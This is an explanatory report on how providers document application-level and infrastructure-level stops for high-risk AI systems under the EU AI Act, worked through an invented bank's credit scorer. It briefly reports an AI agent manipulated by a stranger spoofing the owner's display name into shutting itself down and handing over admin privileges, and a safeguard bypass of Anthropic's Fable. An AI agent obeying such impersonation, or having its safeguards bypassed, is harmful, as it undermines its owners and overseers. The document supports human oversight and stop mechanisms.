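# Documenting Application-Level and Infrastructure-Level Shutdown of High-Risk AI Systems

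## What is the difference between stopping an AI system in its application and stopping it in its infrastructure?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets special requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that scores borrowers, sorts job applicants or runs safety parts of products. People must be able to stop a high-risk system while it is running, and the organisation behind it must document how.

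An application-level stop is a control inside the AI system's own software that makes it refuse new work and either finish or cancel work in progress. An infrastructure-level stop is a control outside the software. It removes something the software needs to run, such as computing power, network access or credentials (the keys and passwords programs use to prove their identity to each other). The application-level stop works only while the software still responds to commands. The infrastructure-level stop is cruder, but it is useful because it should work even when the software does not respond.

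### High-risk systems, providers and the technical file

A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, if it is itself such a product, or if its use is listed in *Annex III* of the Act. Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a collection of worked examples, includes scoring for consumer loans and mortgages under this point. It excludes a chat assistant that helps applicants fill in the form and a tool that handles complaints after the decision, as long as neither takes part in the scoring. A bank may therefore use several AI programs for one loan when only one of them is high-risk.

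The Act exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a credit scoring system can hardly qualify. According to *High-risk AI systems*, an explanation by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and an automated evaluation of someone's economic situation is legally profiling.

These rules do not bind credit scorers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were late. Under the new timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that these dates are fixed even if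 the standards are late, and that a system already in use before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The provider has most of the duties. Under *Article 3* of the Act, this is the organisation that markets an AI system or puts it into service under its own name, whether it built the system itself or had another firm build it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Putting into service includes supply for one's own use, so a bank that builds a scorer for its own lending is both provider and deployer. If the bank buys the scorer from a software company, the company is the provider and must give the bank instructions for use, which explain the system's purpose and proper use. If the company also hosts the model, the bank's staff have the stop button on their screens, but the company controls the means of cutting off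 the computing.

*Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires the provider to draw up a technical file documenting the system before it goes on the market or into service, and to keep the file up to date. The file must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give national authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some systems) enough clear information to check this. They may therefore later test what the file says about how the system is stopped.

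### An invented bank

The two stops differ mostly in timing and reach. In a hypothetical example, a bank has built its own credit-scoring service for consumer loans. The service handles one loan application a second and re-reads its on/off setting every 10 seconds. A separate program holds each decision letter for 15 minutes before sending it.

If someone switches the setting to off just after the service has read it, the service goes on scoring applicants for almost 10 seconds, about 10 more in all. In normal operation, the letter program holds about 900 letters at any moment (15 minutes of applications at one a second).

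### The layers of a deployed system

Processing a loan application involves six layers. The loan officer sees only the top one, the operator's screen, which shows the applicant's details, the score and some buttons.

The application code behind the screen is ordinary software that collects the applicant's data, applies the bank's lending rules to the score and records the decision. It gets the score from the inference service, the program that runs the model. The two are often separate programs, and the application code sends the service a request for each applicant and waits for the answer.

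Both programs run on a container or cloud platform. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A platform such as Kubernetes starts containers, monitors them and replaces those that crash. It usually runs several identical copies of a program, called replicas, so that users don't notice if one fails. Administrators manage the platform through its control plane, which receives commands to start, stop or change what runs there. A bank that prefers not to run the platform itself can rent a managed machine-learning service, which hosts the model at a network address called an endpoint.

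Credentials and network connections come next. The scoring service needs a key and a network route to read the customer database, and the application code needs both to reach the scoring service. The bottom layer is the hardware, meaning the processors and the power supply.

The order is partly for convenience, since credentials and network routes matter at every level, but it fits the technical file reasonably well. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, the Act's list of what the file must contain, has entries for the user interface, the software architecture, the hardware on which the system is meant to run, and the system's interaction with outside hardware and software. It has no entry for the platform. A provider whose infrastructure-level stop acts on the platform therefore has to describe that layer under one of the neighbouring entries, and could easily leave it out.

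### Where each stop acts

Standard Intelligence, a publisher of compliance guidance on the AI Act, describes an application-level stop that begins at the top layer and takes effect in the third. An operator presses a clearly labelled button in the review screen, which sends a command to the inference service. The service stops accepting new requests, completes those it has already begun so that no data is lost, and answers later requests with a suspension notice, so the loan officer does not see an error. This stop requires the screen, the inference service and the connection between them to be working.

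*Infrastructure Kill Switch*, a companion text, describes the infrastructure-level stop as a separate control, hosted away from the main application, that sets the number of replicas of the inference service to zero or, on a managed service, disables the endpoint. If an engineer only kills the running containers, the platform may start new ones, because it is designed to replace lost containers. When the number of replicas is set to zero, the platform shuts down the running copies and starts no others. This does not depend on the inference service, so it works the same way if the service has crashed, hung or fallen under an attacker's control.

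Both texts put this stop at the platform layer only. The definition used here also includes taking away the service's database key or closing its network route, because each halts the service's useful work from outside. These measures leave the service in different states, and a service without its key may still be running and may still hold data it has already read.

The bank's on/off setting is a borderline case that causes confusion. Software teams call such a setting a feature flag and often keep it with an outside company that specialises in them. Standard Intelligence recommends flags for emergency stops, with the inference service checking the flag before each request, and argues that this separates the stop from the application's own code. That seems to me only partly right. Although the setting is stored elsewhere, the running program still has to read it and act on it, and a program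 that has hung can do neither. By the definitions here, a flag is therefore an application-level stop, wherever the bank keeps it. The bank's version is also slower than the recommended one because it checks the flag every 10 seconds instead of before each request.

Different people also tend to control the two stops. Standard Intelligence recommends wide access to the emergency stop, from the second level of its oversight hierarchy upwards, arguing that waiting for senior approval prolongs the harm. *Infrastructure Kill Switch* restricts the infrastructure-level stop to engineers and the person who leads AI governance. This narrower access is sensible for a control that can take down a whole service, but the loan officer who first notices a fault cannot use it.

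Neither stop prevents the bank's letters from going out. Suppose the model has begun to refuse people wrongly, and an engineer sets the inference service to zero replicas. Scoring ends, but over the next 15 minutes the separate letter program still sends the roughly 900 letters it was holding, including the wrong refusals. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, notes that when systems use external tools, actions already under way may continue after the model's endpoint has gone. It also warns that banks' reliability mechanisms can defeat a stop, since traffic may move to another region when one data centre goes offline. Halting the model is a separate task from bringing the whole process to a safe state, in which nothing connected with it causes further harm, so the letter program needs its own stop.

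### Overrides, rollbacks, withdrawals and recalls

People use the word "stop" loosely for several other actions, most commonly for overriding a single output. A loan officer who thinks one refusal is wrong reverses it, and a second later the service scores the next applicant as before. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists this ability separately from the ability to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Overriding is the right response to an isolated error, but the invented service produces 3,600 scores an hour, so people could not reverse the results of a systematic error fast enough.

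A rollback replaces the running version of the system with an earlier one. The service keeps working, or resumes after a short break, so a rollback is a repair. It helps when the latest version introduced the fault, but if the fault lies in the data that feeds every version, the older model will probably repeat it. The Act does not define rollback, but the technical file must relate the current version to previous ones and describe the relevant changes over the system's life, which gives engineers a record of the version they would restore.

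Withdrawal and recall are legal measures. *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers already have. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

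An infrastructure-level stop can be hard to distinguish from a recall. A software company that shuts down its hosted scorer for every client bank has disabled the system's use, which on a literal reading may be a recall. Article 20 lists disabling and recalling as separate options, but the definition of recall includes disabling, and neither article sets a minimum duration. The workable distinction is the reason for the shutdown. An operator stops a system to end harm immediately, often before anyone knows the cause, and may restart it the same afternoon, whereas a provider recalls a system because it has concluded that the system should not be in use. Whoever records a shutdown should note whether it was a stop or a recall, because the duty to inform others may depend on it.

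The public debate about an AI "kill switch" concerns shutdown on a larger scale. The Indian Express (2026) reported in September that California's governor had ordered a panel of experts to consider one for advanced AI systems, and that a stalled federal bill would require the leading AI companies to be able to shut theirs down quickly. The article's main objection was that such systems run in many data centres around the world and cannot be shut down from a single point. This objection is much weaker for a bank with one scoring service, because the bank can list every place where the service runs. The same problem arises on a small scale if the bank forgets a backup copy in a second region.

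### Where the idea of two stops comes from

The Act does not require separate application-level and infrastructure-level stops. Article 14 refers to a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and mentions neither a second mechanism nor the infrastructure. The pairing comes from engineering practice, where independent backups are an old idea, and from compliance guidance that has adopted it. Standard Intelligence's *Practitioners Implementation Guide*, for example, says that every high-risk system "must" have a documented emergency procedure, but only that the architecture "should" provide two independent ways to halt. *Infrastructure Kill Switch* adds that the documentation should cover both, with clear instructions on when to use each. Both texts are online as preview versions of a website, so they are better evidence of how compliance advisers think than of any settled norm.

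A European standard could change this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German listing of a draft standard on human oversight, dates the end of the public enquiry to 7 October 2026. As of that month, the European Parliament's timeline lists only one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Until a standard on oversight exists, having only one stop does not in itself breach Article 14. The provider would still have to explain how people can halt the system if its own software stops responding, and a second stop outside that software is the most direct answer.

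## What does the law require a provider to write down about stopping the system?

A provider's duty to document how a high-risk system can be stopped comes from several provisions of the AI Act. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stop it, Article 11 requires a technical file that demonstrates compliance with Article 14, and Annex IV sets the headings under which the evidence goes. The word "stop" occurs only once in the requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), in Article 14, and does not appear in Annex IV.

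Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces all eight articles from EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, as they stood on 27 July 2026, the day the amendments took effect. The amending regulation changed Article 11 but not Articles 13, 14 and 15 or Annex IV, so earlier commentary on the unchanged provisions still applies.

### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must supply the system so that its overseers can intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or "a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state. The European Commission's plain-language summary above the article covers monitoring, interpreting and overriding but not stopping, so a provider who relied on it would miss this requirement.

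The overseers must be able to stop the system, which is easy to forget when engineers write the documentation. At the invented bank, the overseers are loan officers and their managers. If only the platform engineers can set the scoring service to zero replicas, the overseers cannot use that control to stop it. The bank could assign oversight to the engineers as well, or it could describe how a manager reaches an engineer who must act on the call. A telephone number that someone answers at all hours is arguably "a similar procedure", but it is slow. If a manager takes ten minutes to get through, the service scores another 600 applicants in that time.

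The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to. At the bank, the definition must cover the letter program as well as the scoring.

Article 14(3) divides oversight measures by who puts them in place. The provider builds some into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to set up. An application-level stop naturally belongs in the system, while an infrastructure-level stop can be put in place by either the provider or the deployer. A software company that hosts the scorer for its customers can build the infrastructure-level stop itself. If the bank buys the scorer and runs it on its own cloud account, the company cannot reach the platform, so it can only identify the measure before sale and tell the bank what to set up. The company's documentation should still cover the customer's infrastructure, because Article 14(3) makes the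 provider responsible for identifying the measure even when someone else carries it out.

Many providers rent the platform their system runs on from another company. Under Article 25(4), as amended, the provider and any company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply. This seems to cover a cloud company whose control plane carries out the infrastructure-level stop. If so, the two companies could use the agreement to set how fast the control plane must act on a command and what the provider can do if it cannot log in. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, so a provider that installs Kubernetes itself has nobody to sign with and must rely on its own tests.

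### Where the stop belongs in the technical file

The central entry in the European Commission's edition of Annex IV is point 2(e), which requires an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14. The provider has to work out how much oversight the system needs and explain why the measures it chose are enough, so reporting only that the system has a stop button does not meet this requirement. If the provider has decided on a single stop, its reasons belong in this assessment.

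Point 3 requires detailed information about the monitoring, functioning and control of the system, including foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk and, again, the oversight measures. The provider can describe here how each stop works and which failures it is meant to end.

Point 2(c) requires a description of the architecture that explains how the software components feed into each other. For a stop, the useful details are which component receives the command and which components keep running. The bank's letter program, for example, keeps running after scoring ends. The file should show this whether the bank treats the program as part of the AI system or as outside software. If it is outside software, point 1(b), on interaction with other software, covers it.

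Point 2(b) covers the main design choices, the reasons for them, and any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the requirements. One such choice is the bank's decision to re-read its on/off setting every 10 seconds. Reading it before each request would stop scoring sooner, but every score would depend on a working connection to where the setting is stored. The bank can justify either choice, and point 2(b) requires it to document its reasons.

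Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system, which the provider uses to find and reduce risks under Article 9. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add control measures for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. A stop is a control measure. It limits how many good borrowers a faulty model refuses, but does not make the model less likely to refuse them while it is running. An entry on systematic wrong refusals is therefore more useful if it names the stop and estimates how many applicants the system will wrongly refuse before the stop takes effect.

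Point 2(g) requires the provider to document its testing procedures, its metrics for compliance with the requirements, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Both provisions cover compliance with Article 14, though neither mentions stops. The bank might, for example, write down before the test that scoring must end within 15 seconds of the command, because without a limit set in advance the report would show only that the stop worked once.

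Cybersecurity measures go under point 2(h). An intruder could use the stop to shut down the bank's lending, or disable the stop to keep a corrupted model running. Article 15(5) requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. The access rules for both stops help meet that requirement.

Point 7 matters most in practice for now. It requires a list of the harmonised standards the provider has applied, meaning European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. A provider that has applied none must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements. No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet, so no provider can shorten its account of the stops by citing one.

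The deployer needs a different text, the instructions for use. Article 13(3)(d) requires them to describe the human oversight measures, and Article 13(2) requires the information in them to be concise, complete, correct and clear to deployers. The manager at the bank needs to know what the button does, when to press it and whom to call if nothing happens, but does not need the architecture diagram. Annex IV, point 1(h), also puts the instructions into the technical file, so an auditor can compare the two accounts and is likely to ask why the file describes two stops if the instructions mention only one.

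Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, including those relevant to identifying situations in which it may present a risk. The article does not list the use of a stop button among these events, but someone pressing it is a very clear sign of such a situation, and a provider would struggle to justify not logging it.

### Does the Act require two stops?

Several phrases in the Act suggest that it does not require a second shutdown mechanism. Article 14 allows "a similar procedure" in place of a button. The requirement that overseers be able to stop the system applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If a small lender scored twenty applications a day and an officer read each result before acting on it, the officer could stop the system by ignoring the scores, and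 one documented procedure would probably satisfy the wording.

Article 15(4) seems a better basis for a second stop, but it does not clearly require one. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, guides interpretation of the Act but is not binding. It describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries, whereas Article 14 concerns a person's ability to intervene. Backups can even make stopping harder, since each extra copy of the scorer must also be shut down.

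The stronger argument for a second stop comes from Article 14(1), which requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. A system can still be in use after it has stopped accepting commands. Suppose the bank's scoring service loses its connection to the store that holds its on/off setting and keeps using the last value it read, "on". A manager presses the button and the screen confirms it, but the service goes on scoring 3,600 applicants an hour. Nobody is effectively overseeing it during that time, even if the file describes a working stop button.

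artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* gives this argument some support. It states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and is subject to constraints that it cannot itself override. A control on the platform fits the second part well, since the scoring software has no say in how many copies of itself are running. On the other hand, the recital calls the constraints "in-built", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of limits inside the system. It is also qualified by "where appropriate", as so much of the Act is.

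The duty could become stricter as industry practice changes, even if the text stays the same, because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they meet the requirements. If it becomes normal for hosted AI services to have more than one independent stop, a provider with only one will have more to explain.

The Act is best read as requiring a stop that works in the conditions the provider can foresee, while leaving the number of stops to the provider. A single infrastructure-level stop could be enough if the overseers can trigger it and it leaves the whole process in a safe state. A single application-level stop is hard to defend for a service like the bank's, where scoring can continue after the stop has failed. However, a second control must also be secured and tested, and using it by mistake can take down the whole service. Proportionality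 allows a provider to weigh these drawbacks. A provider that chooses only one stop should record which failures it considered and why the stop would still work if they occurred.

### When the duties begin

The rules on stopping and documentation take effect with the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for credit scorers (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the delay gives businesses more time but does not materially reduce the work.

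Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, whether a system counts as older depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. A software company could therefore keep selling the same scoring system after December 2027 without a compliant technical file. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

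If the bank adds an infrastructure-level stop to an exempt scorer in 2028, it has arguably changed the design and could lose the exemption, because the regulation does not explain how large a change must be to count as significant. It would be perverse if voluntarily adding a safety control subjected the bank to the full set of requirements. A cautious bank can avoid the problem by adding and documenting the stop before the cutoff date.

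The rules are more complicated for makers of regulated products. The amendment moved machinery into the group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices, lifts and similar products, the provider draws up a single technical file that covers both the Act and the product law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply. This provision covers only AI connected with products, so it does not apply to credit scoring.

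Smaller companies may present the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The amendment extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to small mid-caps, the next size up. Companies that use the option must fill in a form that the Commission "shall establish", and notified bodies must accept it. The regulation sets no deadline for the form, so a small provider should plan to write the full file until the form is available. Even with the form, according to White & Case, many of the substantive requirements still apply. The provider of a small scorer would still need a working way to stop it and an explanation of how that works.

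### The draft European standard

More precise rules will most likely come from prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, says it is intended mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The full text costs at least 105 euros, but the public table of contents lists the topics the draft covers.

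The draft puts oversight under risk management and has separate clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on selecting and documenting measures, and on cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time. The Act has no equivalent of the reaction timeframe clause, since Article 14 sets no time within which a stop must work. Such a clause could push providers to compare how fast harm builds with how fast people can respond. At the bank, that would mean comparing the 15 minutes that the letter program holds each letter with the time a manager needs to notice a fault and act.

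According to DIN's published table of contents, the draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It then requires that a person be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring about a "safe state transition". The first three functions match Article 14(4)(d), and the last matches the stop in 14(4)(e). The new wording is sensible because it emphasizes the state the system ends up in rather than the button. Other clauses set conditions for measures that the deployer carries out and limit the risk that may remain after them. These would matter to a software company that relies on its client bank to set up the infrastructure-level stop. The draft closes with clauses on the instructions for use and the technical documentation, and an annex relates its contents to the Act.

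None of the headings mentions a second or independent stop, or infrastructure. The detail under "safe state transition" may cover them, but a provider should not rely on the standard to settle the question of two stops.

The draft is past its German public enquiry, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British version to 30 July 2026. The committee must address the comments before it can produce a final text. The EU must then publish a reference to the standard in the Official Journal before the standard counts as harmonised and a provider can list it as such under point 7 of Annex IV. The Commission must separately issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could also cover stopping the system.

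### Spain's guide

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has already published a non-binding guide to how it interprets Article 14. The guide, revised on 10 December 2025, came out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with technical advisers and likely regulators. AESIA planned to update it once the amendments passed.

The guide distinguishes systems in which a person approves every action from systems in which a person reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. Whichever type a deployer chooses, AESIA says the system "must have a mechanism that allows its immediate deactivation". This requirement is stricter than the Act because it omits "as appropriate and proportionate" and adds "immediate", a word that does not appear in Article 14. The organisation may also have a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system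 supported.

Immediate deactivation can prevent a system from reaching a safe state. If the bank cut off its scoring service mid-request, some applicants could be left with an incomplete record and no decision. The guide does not resolve this conflict. Its two running examples, an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, show how a person checks each proposed dose or payment but not how anyone switches the system off, although how the pump stops matters to a patient who depends on it.

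AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, because the effects on people's rights can be hard to reverse. This would be expensive for the invented bank, which would need 60 officers working at every moment if each application took one minute to validate. A bank that reviews only a sample depends much more on being able to stop the system, and the assessment under point 2(e) should reflect that.

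The guide lists 32 items that can help build the technical file and assigns each to the provider, the deployer or both. The last item requires the provider's technical and user manuals to describe how the deployer can interrupt the system. Two others require the deployer to document the level of autonomy it has chosen and the governance procedure that goes with it. For a software company and its client bank, this division is useful because it shows that the manual is only part of the record. The guide is out of date in referring readers to Part 1 of the European draft for human oversight, since DIN now lists Part 1 as covering only logging.

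### Other countries

Few other laws cover stopping AI in even this much detail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Perez notes that Article 14 of the EU Act also leaves open who may stop a system, when, what counts as a safe state, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A provider has to answer these questions itself, and the technical file is the natural place to do so.

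Perez also studied stops in practice, using two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, roughly 80 percent involved no stop. This figure probably overstates how often stops fail to happen, because a system that someone halts early may never cause a harm that gets reported. Where a stop was possible but did not occur, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic harms, which would include wrongly refused loans, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents that act on their own. On this evidence, a credit scorer's file should document who has the authority to stop the system at least as carefully as it documents the mechanism.

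One of his examples is an escalator accident in a station near Boston. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of the escalator and became caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. A clearly labelled button that anyone may use is about the simplest way to stop a machine, but it still depended on someone deciding to press it.

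Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. In the United States, Perez found that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required the capability for a "full shutdown".

The American proposals of 2026 concern the most advanced general models, so they would not apply to a bank's credit-scoring system. A member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, a month after the government had shown that it could force a stop without such a law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not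 restore full access until 1 July. A provider documenting how to stop its system should know beforehand whether it can do so for one group of users, because otherwise it will have to stop the system for all of them.

As of early October 2026, Congress had not enacted any law on stopping AI systems. Supporters of any bill that does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027 would have to reintroduce it.

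## How does an application-level stop work, and how does it fail?

An application-level stop runs inside the system's own software. Someone presses a control, the software checks who pressed it and changes a stored setting, and every running copy of the service reads the new value. The service then refuses new work and deals with the work it has already begun. Any of these steps can fail, often without any sign on the operator's screen.

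### One press of the button

Suppose a lending manager at the invented bank notices that the model is refusing applicants with long, clean repayment records. She presses the stop button on her review screen, then confirms, a step that prevents an accidental press from halting lending. The screen sends a request to the program that stores the on/off setting.

That program authenticates the request by checking that it comes from the manager's account and that the account has permission to stop scoring. If these checks are weak, the program can accept a request from the wrong person. Perez describes an AI agent (a program in which a model acts through software tools) that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

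Strict checks can lock out the right person. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a large outage on 18 November 2025. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach their control panel because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems also kept its own staff away from tools they needed for the repair. The bank's manager would have the same problem if her login ran on the failing platform.

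Once the request passes, the program changes the setting from on to off. Commercial services that store such settings also log who made the change and when, as Standard Intelligence points out, so the bank has a record of the change.

Each copy of the inference service that reads the new value stops scoring and answers further requests with a "suspended" notice. The bank's code should respond by marking the loan application as waiting for a loan officer. If the code treated any answer without a score as a failed credit check, it would refuse every applicant, and the stop would cause the harm it was supposed to end. If the code treated the notice as a temporary network fault, it would keep resending the same requests, and the service would receive the whole backlog when it resumed.

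### Finishing or cancelling work in progress

If scoring one applicant takes two seconds, the bank has about two applications in progress at any moment. Standard Intelligence recommends finishing them, which produces at most a couple more suspect scores and avoids the incomplete records that cancelling could leave. The service can finish the calculation without acting on the score, and Standard Intelligence lists holding pending decisions among the immediate steps after a stop.

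Long jobs, however, should stop partway through. Suppose the bank also re-scores 36,000 existing customers every night at ten a second, which takes an hour. Letting that job run to the end would amount to ignoring the stop, so it should finish the current customer, record how far it got, and halt. Every service also needs a time limit for finishing work after a stop, after which it cancels whatever remains, because a stuck request never finishes.

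Perez cites a machinery standard that distinguishes cutting power immediately from making a controlled stop and then cutting power. An AI provider could offer a similar choice, letting work in progress finish by default and cancelling it when even one more output could do serious damage.

### Feature flags and the delay they add

Feature flags like the bank's on/off setting let a team change how software behaves without building and installing a new release. Teams mostly use flags to introduce a new function to a few users before everyone gets it. Flags also make good stops, because a new release is slow. *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy*, on the engineering blog tianpan.co, puts the usual time for reversing a release at 20 to 40 minutes.

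Copies of a service receive flag changes by polling or streaming. With polling, each copy requests the current settings at fixed intervals, as the bank's does every 10 seconds. *Polling Modes & Caching*, from the flag software vendor ConfigCat, gives a default interval of 60 seconds, which customers can shorten to one. With streaming, each copy keeps a connection open and receives changes as they happen. LaunchDarkly, another vendor, gives a typical delay of under 200 milliseconds for streaming and advises customers to poll only where streaming does not suit them.

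If copies of the service poll every T seconds and the manager presses the button at a random moment, each copy takes T/2 seconds on average to detect the stop, and T seconds at most. If r applications arrive per second, the service scores about rT/2 more applicants on average and rT at most. The bank receives one application per second, so r = 1.

| How the stop reaches the service | Longest wait | Extra applicants, average | Extra applicants, most |
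|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming (LaunchDarkly's typical figure) | 0.2 seconds | usually none | 1 |
| Polling every 10 seconds (the bank) | 10 seconds | 5 | 10 |
| Polling every 60 seconds (ConfigCat's default) | 60 seconds | 30 | 60 |
| Reversing a release (tianpan.co's estimate) | 20 to 40 minutes | – | 1,200 to 2,400 |

Running more copies lengthens the average wait for the last copy to stop, but it doesn't change the average number of extra applicants, because the copies share the same flow of applications. With n copies polling at independent times, the wait averages T × n/(n + 1), or 8 seconds for four copies. The bank's worst case is the full 10-second polling interval plus two seconds to finish work in progress, or about 12 seconds, which is within the 15-second limit it wrote down for its test. With ConfigCat's default interval, the bank would miss that limit most of the time.

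The human part of the delay is much larger. According to tianpan.co, even a very good team rarely takes less than five minutes to detect a fault and have an engineer change the flag, and the bank would handle 300 applicants in that time. Polling every second instead of every ten would spare four or five applicants on average, while noticing the fault one minute sooner would spare 60. The blog therefore recommends letting the software change the flag itself when a measured signal crosses a threshold, and telling a person afterwards.

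### How much to stop

The scope of a stop is how much it halts. The widest scope is everything, and the narrowest useful scope is often one function. The bank could keep separate flags for scoring new applicants and for the nightly re-scoring, and halt either alone. A software company that hosts a scorer for twenty banks might stop it for one customer whose income data have become corrupted. A bank trying out a new model on a tenth of its applications could stop that model version and return those applications to the old one.

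An application-level stop can also have positions between "on" and "off". tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed* suggests several, including switching to a simpler model with a longer record of stability and declining to answer in doubtful cases. A loan scorer could also keep approving loans but pass every refusal to an officer. That would suit a fault that produces wrong refusals, as long as the bank has enough officers to review them.

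The earlier tianpan.co piece argues, without giving figures, that most real incidents call for a narrow stop. That claim probably fits ordinary business software better than credit scoring. A narrow stop works only if someone knows where the fault is, and a manager looking at a run of strange refusals usually doesn't. The cautious order is to stop everything, find the cause, and then restart the parts it does not affect. This delays some loans for a while but prevents the wrong refusals that would continue if the stop were too narrow.

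Software can also separate users only by what it knows about them. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 therefore affected far more people than the foreign nationals named in the government's order. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It could separate its models, however, so it disabled only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and left the others running (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

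The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Those four and a half hours are weak evidence of how fast the mechanism was, because Anthropic's leaders were also arguing their case with officials after they learned of the rules, and the company's statement describes its decision but not how it cut access. As Perez notes, Anthropic already had the technical means to do so. The parties disagreed about who should have the authority to stop the models, what evidence would justify it, and whose judgement should be final.

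Anthropic also had a much narrower control. Perez explains that Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, but that Fable ran behind classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject. These diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Before Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, it trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Blocking by subject thus replaced shutting off the whole model, but the new classifier took more than two weeks to build.

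The bank knows each applicant's country of residence, branch and loan type, so it could build stops around these. It should be reluctant to collect nationality just to allow a narrower stop, because it could also misuse that information.

### Where the chain breaks

The simplest failure is code that never reads the setting. Suppose the bank's nightly re-scoring job loads the model directly instead of calling the inference service. The manager's button would stop the scoring of new applicants, but at midnight the job would still score 36,000 customers with the faulty model. A check inside the inference service covers only the programs that use the service, so the provider has to find every other path to the model and give each its own check. The tianpan.co posts recommend a separate flag for each important operation, including background jobs.

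An application-level stop can also fail because someone deletes its flag. The second of those posts describes a team that introduces an AI feature behind a flag and, once every user has the feature, deletes the flag in a routine clean-up. Weeks later the model misbehaves, and the engineer on call can switch it off only with a new release. A stop has to last as long as the feature does, unlike a launch flag, which is temporary. The post suggests giving the stop its own name and marking it as permanent, so that neither an automated clean-up tool nor a hurried reviewer mistakes it for a leftover.

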